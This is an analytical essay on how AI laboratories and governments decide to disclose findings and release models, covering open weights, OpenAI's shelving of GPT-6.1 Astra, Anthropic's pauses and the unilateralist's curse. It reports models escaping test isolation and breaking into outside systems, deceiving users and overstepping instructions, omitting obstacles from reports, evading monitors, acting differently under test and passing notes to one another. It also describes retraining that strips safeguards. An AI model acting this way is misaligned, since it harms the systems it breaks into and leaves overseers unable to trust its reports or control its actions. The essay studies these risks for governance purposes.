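That was an easier case, because the attack threatened no system in use. But outside review matters more when the public can't see the evidence. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, has 21 members, mostly from universities, and exists partly to advise on how to disclose a break. A few of them could examine the December findings under a confidentiality agreement and say publicly whether the threat is as limited as officials claim, without naming the algorithms. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and thinks NIST rather than the NSA should speak for the government.

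CIRG also asked AI laboratories to report which systems their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried. These reports normally have few drawbacks and help defenders know what they can still rely on. They are riskier while a weakness is being kept secret. If a company listed ten common algorithms and reported that nine had resisted attack, readers would look closely at the tenth.

### The NSA's two roles

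The US government has more influence over these findings than a software maker has over a flaw in its product. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, carried in The Jerusalem Post). One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

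On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field because encryption is a matter of national security.

A first look would help the NSA warn the operators of military networks before anyone else learned of a weakness. It would also let the agency read other people's messages for as long as the weakness stayed secret, which would give it a reason to prefer a long delay. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the December weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new doesn't settle this, because his agency heard about it from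 the Americans.

The 2017 charter addresses this conflict by requiring an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret to persuade other departments, and the board to reconsider the decision every year. The charter covers flaws held by the government, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether their findings had gone through that process or any similar review. If not, the companies could ask for a review and publish the date of the next one without revealing anything about the mathematics.

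## Open model weights: which side must prove its case

Coordinated disclosure suits flaws that a maker can patch, but the developer of an *open-weight model* (one whose weights anyone can download) can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why weights are the hardest case

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people use through the company's servers. When outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released that August, though it could slow the model's spread by ending downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

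Filters and bans work only on the developer's own servers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so each copy keeps the refusals, but further training can remove them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples can undo, within minutes, even the methods designed to resist such retraining.

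Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. The institute and its partners found this more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as safeguards added later. But Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They are also unsure whether filtering can separate skills as closely linked as attacking and defending a computer network.

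### Two opposite defaults

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that powerful open models should be "permitted by default" and that a government must meet several conditions before restricting one. Its evidence of harm must reach a minimum level of confidence. The risk must be unacceptable even after counting the benefits of release, and there must not be a less burdensome way to reduce it, such as fixing vulnerable software or checking who orders custom DNA.

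Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, instead put the burden of proof on those who want to open a model. They argue that developers should do so "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Many existing models might meet this standard. For a more capable model, a developer could let only vetted researchers download the weights, or let people experiment with the model in a closed environment without giving them the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

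Both sides cite the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The AI Frontiers article relies on its findings that experts disagreed about the chance of losing control of AI and that AI's effect on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders was unclear. Özcan and colleagues cite it for a broad consensus that future models will very probably significantly help people of average expertise create pathogens or attack computer systems. Both readings can be right, because the first concerns what researchers had shown so far and the second is about future models.

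The AI Frontiers article also claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That claim is now out of date for cyberattacks. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, also escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's system.

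The hardest disagreement is about weak evidence. Suppose half of an expert panel puts the chance of serious harm from a release at 0.1% and the other half at 10%. The average is about 5%, which is above the 2% threshold worked out earlier for a harm 50 times as large as the loss from withholding. But the experts disagree too widely for 5% to be a confident estimate. A government that needed confident evidence of harm would have to allow the release, while a developer that needed credible evidence of safety would have to withhold the model.

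Demanding confidence that a release would do harm before restricting it makes most sense when it is possible to act later on better evidence. The AI Frontiers article compares limits on AI to limits on speech, groceries, electricity and the web, but published weights can't be recalled the way a supermarket recalls contaminated lettuce. Requiring developers to prove safety instead could amount to a ban by default, because if anyone can strip out the safeguards, a developer may never be able to show that it has mitigated the risks of a powerful model. Under a ban, hospitals and small companies would have to rent AI from a few large firms, and couldn't inspect it or keep their data to themselves. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

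The two sides are closer on procedure. The AI Frontiers article would accept, if necessary, a rule that developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons. This would give the developer the burden of production, which is sensible because nobody else can test the model before release. The government would keep the burden of persuasion, whereas the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* would place both burdens on the developer.

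### A default of release, with conditions for changing it

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a default of release together with a method for reconsidering it. Its telecommunications agency, NTIA, found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, and too little to rule out restrictions later. NTIA's *Recommendations* set out three steps for the government:

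1. Collect evidence about what open and closed models can do, and about their risks and benefits.
2. Compare this evidence with thresholds chosen beforehand for each risk.
3. If the evidence crosses a threshold, consider acting, for example by restricting access to the weights or by making a likely target harder to attack.

NTIA argued that a ban would also stop people from gathering the evidence needed to judge whether it was right. It would, but evidence from an open release may come too late to be useful. NTIA's answer was to watch closed models, which tend to gain the same abilities some months before open ones, so that officials could see a danger coming before anybody released the weights.

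NTIA set a fairly high standard of proof. It wanted the government to consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit, and said restrictions on access should require significant evidence. It also wanted officials to ask whether they could address a risk without restricting the weights. If a model helped people make a dangerous object, for instance, the government might control the materials instead.

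This is a much better plan for reassessment than OpenAI had for GPT-2, but NTIA left others to set the thresholds and did not say which agency would decide whether the evidence had crossed one. NTIA also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

Thresholds can also go out of date quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined the models of concern partly by size, as those with at least tens of billions of parameters. By the following spring, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat an older one with 70 billion on several tests. A threshold based on capability would last longer, though capability is harder to measure than size.

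### What became of the monitoring

The government doesn't appear to have formally ended this scheme, but its priorities changed. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the 2023 order, which directed the government to collect the results of developers' safety tests. NTIA had counted those results as part of its evidence.

That July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. Under the plan, the decision to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should create a supportive environment for open models. NTIA would now help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, would work with developers to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks. Officials would therefore still collect some of the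 evidence NTIA wanted, but the plan's passage on open models sets no threshold for reconsidering the default.

An executive order in early June 2026 directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers could then volunteer such models for government review before release.

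On 4 August officials showed companies the framework for this review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing sources, that the framework covered only closed models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The government would have 30 days to review closed models. But Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials said at the same round of meetings that they were considering adding open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a *Wired* report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the most advanced closed ones.

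The public still can't check which version applies. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published the framework and that its coverage was still unclear. A developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know whether the government expects to see them first, and companies that officials didn't invite in August had no way to find out.

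If the government is going to review any models before release, it should start with open ones. When officials find a danger in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can still withdraw the model. But a review can prevent the spread of open weights only during the 30 days before release.

MacCarthy also wants the review to cover open models. One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. He replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them.

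The other objection is that the government couldn't enforce a ban on a model that failed. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. Enforcing a ban through them would keep the model away from most businesses and casual users. It would do much less to stop a foreign government or a criminal group that already has a copy, which is why he also wants cooperation with China.

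A voluntary American review has little influence over Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3 or Qwen. If the review delayed only American models, some users would switch to Chinese ones that nobody in the US government had tested before release. This risk is a good reason to keep the review short but a weak reason to skip it, because an American developer may release a model with an ability that no Chinese model has yet.

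### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI took on the burden of showing that gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, was safe enough to release. It postponed the release in June 2025 and again in July, the second time to run more safety tests.

Anyone could retrain OpenAI's model after its release, so the company would have learned little from testing only the version it planned to publish. It therefore trained copies, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and at biology tasks related to creating a threat, and then measured how dangerous they had become. The UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of worst-case test a crucial step before an open release.

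OpenAI reported that the retrained copies did worse than o3, a closed model it had already rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it on 5 August.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and outside experts commented on the method. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) nevertheless describes the decision to release the model as made without external oversight. That is fair in the sense that the outside experts could advise OpenAI but couldn't stop the release.

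People soon published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals stripped out. OpenAI's test had assumed they would, so this doesn't show that OpenAI made a mistake. A more serious worry is that the test estimated the worst that OpenAI's own staff could do in summer 2025. Attackers can keep improving a downloaded model for years, using training methods and tools that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it. A developer could allow for this by requiring the copies it retrains for testing to fall well short of the danger level.

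Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. They may have judged the risks carefully in private, but as Özcan and colleagues point out, outsiders have no way to check.

### What to compare a model with

OpenAI's comparison with existing models tested marginal risk, and the result of such a test depends heavily on the baseline. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. The example is alarming, but to establish that releasing the model added any risk, someone would also have to show that the answer was correct and more useful than what the same person could find with a search engine or an older model.

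General test scores can't settle this either, because a model can be better at mathematics and programming and still be worse at biology. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues see this as one company withholding a model for safety while another releases a similar one. They may be right, but only a test of the particular danger would show whether the two models are similar in that respect.

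Closed models are also a misleading baseline. A closed model may contain as much knowledge as an open one, but its developer can block answers, detect repeated attempts and ban the user. The fair comparison is with what an attacker can get out of the closed model, which may be much less than it contains.

Comparing each model with the best open one already available has the same weakness as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree that a new open model may be up to 5% more dangerous than the last. After ten more releases, the newest could be 63% more dangerous than the first, even if every developer followed the rule. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this. OpenAI's "high" risk level works somewhat like one, but the company writes the definition and could change it.

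### How far open models trail closed ones

Both marginal risk and NTIA's plan depend on how long open models take to match closed ones, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite a later one in *Untangling AI Openness*. The table also includes the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 result and the range given by Casper and colleagues.

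| Estimate | How far open models trail | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 5 to 22 months | Varies with the task |
| Casper and colleagues, from work published in 2024 and 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Overall ability |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months on average | Overall ability |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity tests |

The figures don't show whether the gap is still shrinking, because the researchers measured different things, and the newest figure covers only cybersecurity. But the gap is well under a year in both of the latest figures.

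The case for withholding a model for long is weaker when an open equivalent will appear soon. If a model would cause $600 million of harm spread evenly over five years, withholding it prevents $120 million of that harm when an open equivalent appears after a year, but only $40 million when one appears after four months. Users also lose less, because they can switch to the equivalent sooner, so the threshold formula may give much the same answer. But a company has to pay for vetting applicants and guarding the weights however little harm this prevents, and an expensive system is hard to justify for four months of protection. A simple delay costs less and could still be worthwhile if defenders used it to fix their software.

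A company like Anthropic can use these estimates to judge roughly how soon its closed models' abilities will become widely available. They are less useful to the developer of the best open model, which needs to know how far behind the next open developer is. That gap may be only a few weeks, as it was for gpt-oss. If it is that short, withholding the model achieves very little unless other developers withhold theirs too.

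The same short gap leaves governments little time to act. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous new ability on 1 January, and officials take two months to confirm it and three more to agree on a rule for open weights. If open models trail by a year, the rule comes seven months before they have the ability, but if they trail by four months, it comes a month too late. Five months is not a pessimistic estimate, since more than four months after the June 2026 order, the public still didn't know whether the federal review covered open models.

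Governments could save time by choosing thresholds and responses before they need them, as NTIA recommended. For example, officials could decide now that if any closed model can break into a typical hospital network without human help, hospitals will get emergency money for repairs and American developers will hold back open models with the same ability until the repairs are done. The four months would then go to making repairs rather than debating the response. Testing closed models before companies release them would give governments more warning.

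Developers can also gain some time by offering a model through their own servers before they release its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on this kind of staged deployment. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public in this way on 9 July 2026 and disclosed the break-in less than a month later, on 5 August. In August it was planning to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Offering that version on Meta's servers for a month or two first would use up part of the four to seven months, but Meta could still fix any fault found in that time.

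## Frontier models held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back closed models in autumn 2026, although releasing a closed model is less risky than publishing weights because the developer can change or withdraw it after launch. OpenAI also began to require evidence of safety before a model could move from research to staff use and then to the public.

### OpenAI's standard before the autumn

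In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. It also warned that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework.

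*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's standard for releasing dangerous models. This version of the framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI can release a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. Whoever wants to release a model therefore has the burden of proof, but the word "sufficiently" leaves vague how much proof they need.

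OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Few laboratories have stated what would trigger a reassessment. But because this trigger is a rival's release, a less careful developer could lead OpenAI to lower its own standard.

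*Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched the model that month, so a Critical rating doesn't prevent a release, though it does require stronger safeguards.

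### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. People expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

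Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to weak results in alignment testing. The model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive people and to overstep its instructions in order to finish a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls this combination potentially dangerous. A user who leaves a model to work alone relies on its report of what it did, so deception makes overstepping harder to notice.

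It isn't clear that OpenAI had stated the bar beforehand. Neither deception nor overstepping was a tracked category in its 2025 framework. The nearest entries, such as undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming, were on a separate list of research topics for which OpenAI was still developing tests. If it later set a bar for deception, it doesn't appear to have published it. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a bar set in advance or whether staff saw the results and then decided they were too bad to release it.

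This matters little for the decision to shelve the model, because OpenAI gave up a launch and had no obvious commercial reason to be too strict, but it matters more for the next decision, when OpenAI had a replacement ready to sell.

### What had changed by November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model's behaviour with that of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions.

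A comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra would explain the change of decision, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that model's scores. Both decisions would fit a rule that a new model must behave about as well as the last one released, since GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than earlier models and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI used this rule, it must have decided how much the better workplace results could make up for the omissions, but it didn't publish how it weighed them.

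Such a rule would also be too lenient for a model that people trust with more work. Suppose two models each overstep their instructions in one in 1,000 tasks. If users give the newer one five times as many unsupervised tasks, it will overstep five times as often, even though its test score is the same.

However, the new model was generally harder to monitor than earlier ones in ordinary tests, according to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026). In some sabotage tests it more often evaded monitors that could read only its written reasoning. It rarely evaded monitors that could see everything it did, which is reassuring if OpenAI uses monitors of that kind. The model also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass without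 being safer.

Testing successive versions until one passes also raises the chance of releasing an unsafe model. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a set of alignment tests by luck. If a company tests up to three unsafe versions and releases the first that passes, it has about a 49% chance of releasing one. Outsiders therefore can't judge a pass without knowing how many earlier versions failed. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing at least one failure, since it could have released the next version without mentioning it.

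Early users give some further evidence. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as highly intelligent but "pretty misaligned", with a common tendency to expand its task. This is one reviewer's judgement and isn't comparable to a controlled test, but the fault closely resembles the one that helped to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Reviews between research and release

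OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* came out on 18 November, a day after GPT-6.2 Astra. It divides a model's life into three stages. Staff must put both the model and its safeguards through a safety review before the model can move to the next stage, so by default it stays at its current one. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
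|---|---|---|
| Research | In sealed environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In employees' ordinary work, outside the sealed environment | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring |
| Release | Among outside people and organisations | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigation |

Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it would behave. Before a public release, the company runs more tests and re-examines any alarms the model set off during staff use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Staff use thus serves as an early stage of release and can reveal faults that short tests miss.

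OpenAI wants the evidence for these decisions to become full safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce these structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A review based on today's documents may therefore be much weaker than the term "safety case" suggests.

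OpenAI writes the case, judges it and makes the final decision. 日本時事新聞's summary of the November rules doesn't identify which staff write the case. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's safety leaders, may check the decision at each stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's advice, and a safety committee of the board oversees these decisions. So an executive who wants to launch a model can overrule advisers who think it is unsafe, and only the board is in a position to object.

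Outside testers can supply evidence, but the rules don't appear to give them a vote, which would leave a company able to approve or stop a release on its own. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a private company deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

### One Anthropic model with two levels of access

On 9 November Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has similar programmes for vetted security experts and life scientists.

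Anthropic manages access to what the model can do rather than to the model itself. The public doesn't get the most dangerous help, but an applicant can get it by showing a legitimate need. For example, a hospital's security team may need to ask how an attack works, and a filter often can't distinguish that team from the attacker. Vetting the team lets Anthropic keep a strict filter for everyone else.

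The arrangement works only for a closed model, and it depends heavily on Fable's filter. If the filter fails, members of the public can get much of what Mythos offers without applying for access.

### When Anthropic will resume general release

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its *misuse classifiers*, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

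It makes sense to require better filters for more capable models. If a successful misuse of the new model would do ten times as much harm, the filter has to let through a tenth as many dangerous requests to keep the expected harm the same. If the old filter caught 99% of them, the new one would have to catch 99.9%.

But a filter can improve in several ways, and Amodei's announcement doesn't specify which one counts. Suppose a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. If the filter catches 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. Anthropic could also keep the 99% filter and ban each account after five blocked requests, which would cut the chance to about 5% for an attacker with one account. An attacker with 20 accounts would still have 100 tries.

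Anthropic could also make the filter stop more attackers by blocking anything that looks suspicious, but this would block more biology students too. A useful condition would therefore, at a minimum, limit both how often skilled testers can get dangerous help within a fixed time and how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

Anthropic set the standard, found that its own filters fell short, and will presumably decide when they are good enough. OpenAI is in a similar position with GPT-6.1 Astra, except that Anthropic named the fault it has to fix before releasing more models. Anthropic could let others check whether it has met that condition by publishing the numbers and asking an outside group to run the test. SecureBio, one of the evaluators now working inside the company, would be a natural choice for the biology filters.

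The pause has a condition but no date. Anthropic's other delay does have a date. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company postpones the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The date guarantees a reassessment, but "satisfied" is no more precise than OpenAI's "bar".

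Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have seen caution as good for the business, or something else may have moved the price that day. The rise makes it harder to treat the delay as proof that Anthropic made a sacrifice, although it still gave up early sales from the launches it postponed. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

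### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

Anthropic and OpenAI both have much more powerful models than the ones they have released. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, 24 November). The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

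Two of the reasons directly affect safety cases. Training by trial and reward can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a higher score, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor them. If a model can deceive its testers, good test results are weak evidence that it is safe, and its developers may never be able to meet a demanding standard of proof. A default of withholding would then keep the model inside the company indefinitely.

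The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't give the share of staff who hold this view. Worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind, and they know more about the unreleased models than almost any outsider. Some of them also fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

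### The risks of internal use

The limit Anthropic identifies in its reply applies more to GPT-6.1 Astra than to Anthropic's own pause. Better misuse filters protect against outsiders, who can't misuse a withheld model unless someone steals it. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its own behaviour, and a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions can do so to the company's staff even while it is withheld from the public.

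A model that OpenAI's staff use can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing infrastructure. If a model did something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, a billion tasks from the public would lead to 100,000 incidents, while a million tasks from staff would lead to 100. Withholding the model from the public would prevent nearly all the incidents, but the remaining 100 could involve the systems that OpenAI uses to build and control its models.

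The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, without any model being released. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during that test. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the laboratories often haven't been through much safety testing.

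Testers need to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, but then the model's isolation has to work. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically and says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also monitors all internal use of its frontier models.

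Formal rules cover internal use less fully than release. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risks under California and EU law. In some cases, it covers models used only inside the company, for the risk that they get around human oversight. A company could therefore avoid some checks by not releasing a model.

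Some people would keep frontier models inside the companies and share the benefits through narrower products. This could work in some fields. If a company used an unreleased model to prove a theorem and published the proof, for example, everyone could use the proof without having the model. But the companies would have an advantage that nobody else could match, and outside researchers couldn't look for faults in the models.

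A withheld model can also help its developer build a more dangerous one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, a level it compared to giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable engineer. Restricting the model to OpenAI's own staff would have denied the public a useful product but done little to slow the development of the next model, which might be harder to control.

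Anthropic has also started to restrict its own use of its frontier models. It delayed full internal deployment of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will also wait two weeks before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Two weeks may be too short to find the most serious faults, since OpenAI's models had been passing notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face.

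## Who decides, and what makes the decision credible

OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't safe enough to release, and Anthropic will decide when its filters are good enough to end its pause. Both companies may be right, but outsiders mostly have to trust them. In 2019 Crootof asked who should weigh the risks of a piece of research, and listed the researchers, their institution, an independent board inside or outside it, a private or government body, and a domestic or international organisation as candidates. Courts belong on the list too, because they can block a publication or overrule a government that tries to block one.

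### Five possible decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Knowledge | Interest | Speed | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Knows the work best, but may know little about attackers | Gains credit by publishing | Can decide in a day | Employer and colleagues |
| Company | Knows the work and its own products | May gain or lose money either way | Days to months | Shareholders, and regulators where a law applies |
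| Independent board | Depends on its members and on what researchers show them | Can exclude people with a stake | Weeks to months | Whoever appoints it |
| Government agency | May have secret intelligence about attackers | May want to use the research itself | Days for an order, years for new rules | Elected politicians and courts |
| Court | Learns the subject from the two sides | Normally none | Days for a temporary order, much longer for a final ruling | Higher courts |

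Researchers sometimes decide well without anyone supervising them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers in 1940 for fear of a German atomic bomb. One contained measurements suggesting that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements were wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But the physicists who withheld the papers feared a common enemy, whereas AI companies compete with each other.

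Crootof suggested that different harms may need different bodies, because each institution has its own strengths. A board of biologists could judge whether a protein sequence would help someone make a toxin, but not whether an attack on encryption works. A national agency can warn its own country's hospitals but has less reason to care about foreign ones, so an international body might be better for research that could start a pandemic. But one AI model can be dangerous in several ways. If separate boards for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control can each block it, a mistake by any of them is enough to stop a harmless model.

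### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who can act alone matters, as well as who they are. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning groups, any of which could publish the same finding. Each group estimates, with some error, whether publishing would do more good than harm. If publishing would be harmful, the group that most overestimates the benefit may still publish, which releases the finding even if every other group withholds it.

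If each of N groups wrongly judges a harmful finding to be safe with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose nine laboratories discover the same dangerous method and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 61%, even if none is greedy or reckless. If they all followed a majority vote, the method would be published only if at least five made the same mistake, which has about a 0.09% chance of happening.

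Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The groups could share their evidence and reasoning, though this may itself spread the dangerous information. A group could also become more cautious when it knows that others could publish but haven't. A laboratory that is alone in wanting to publish should suspect that it has overestimated the value of publishing, just as the winner of an auction should suspect that they have overestimated what the item is worth. In one version of their model, the true value of publishing and the error in each group's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. A single group should publish if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and to 1 with four.

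The third remedy is to defer to a vote, a law or an institution, even when the group still thinks its own judgment is right. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because tall people are no more likely than others to overestimate the value of publishing.

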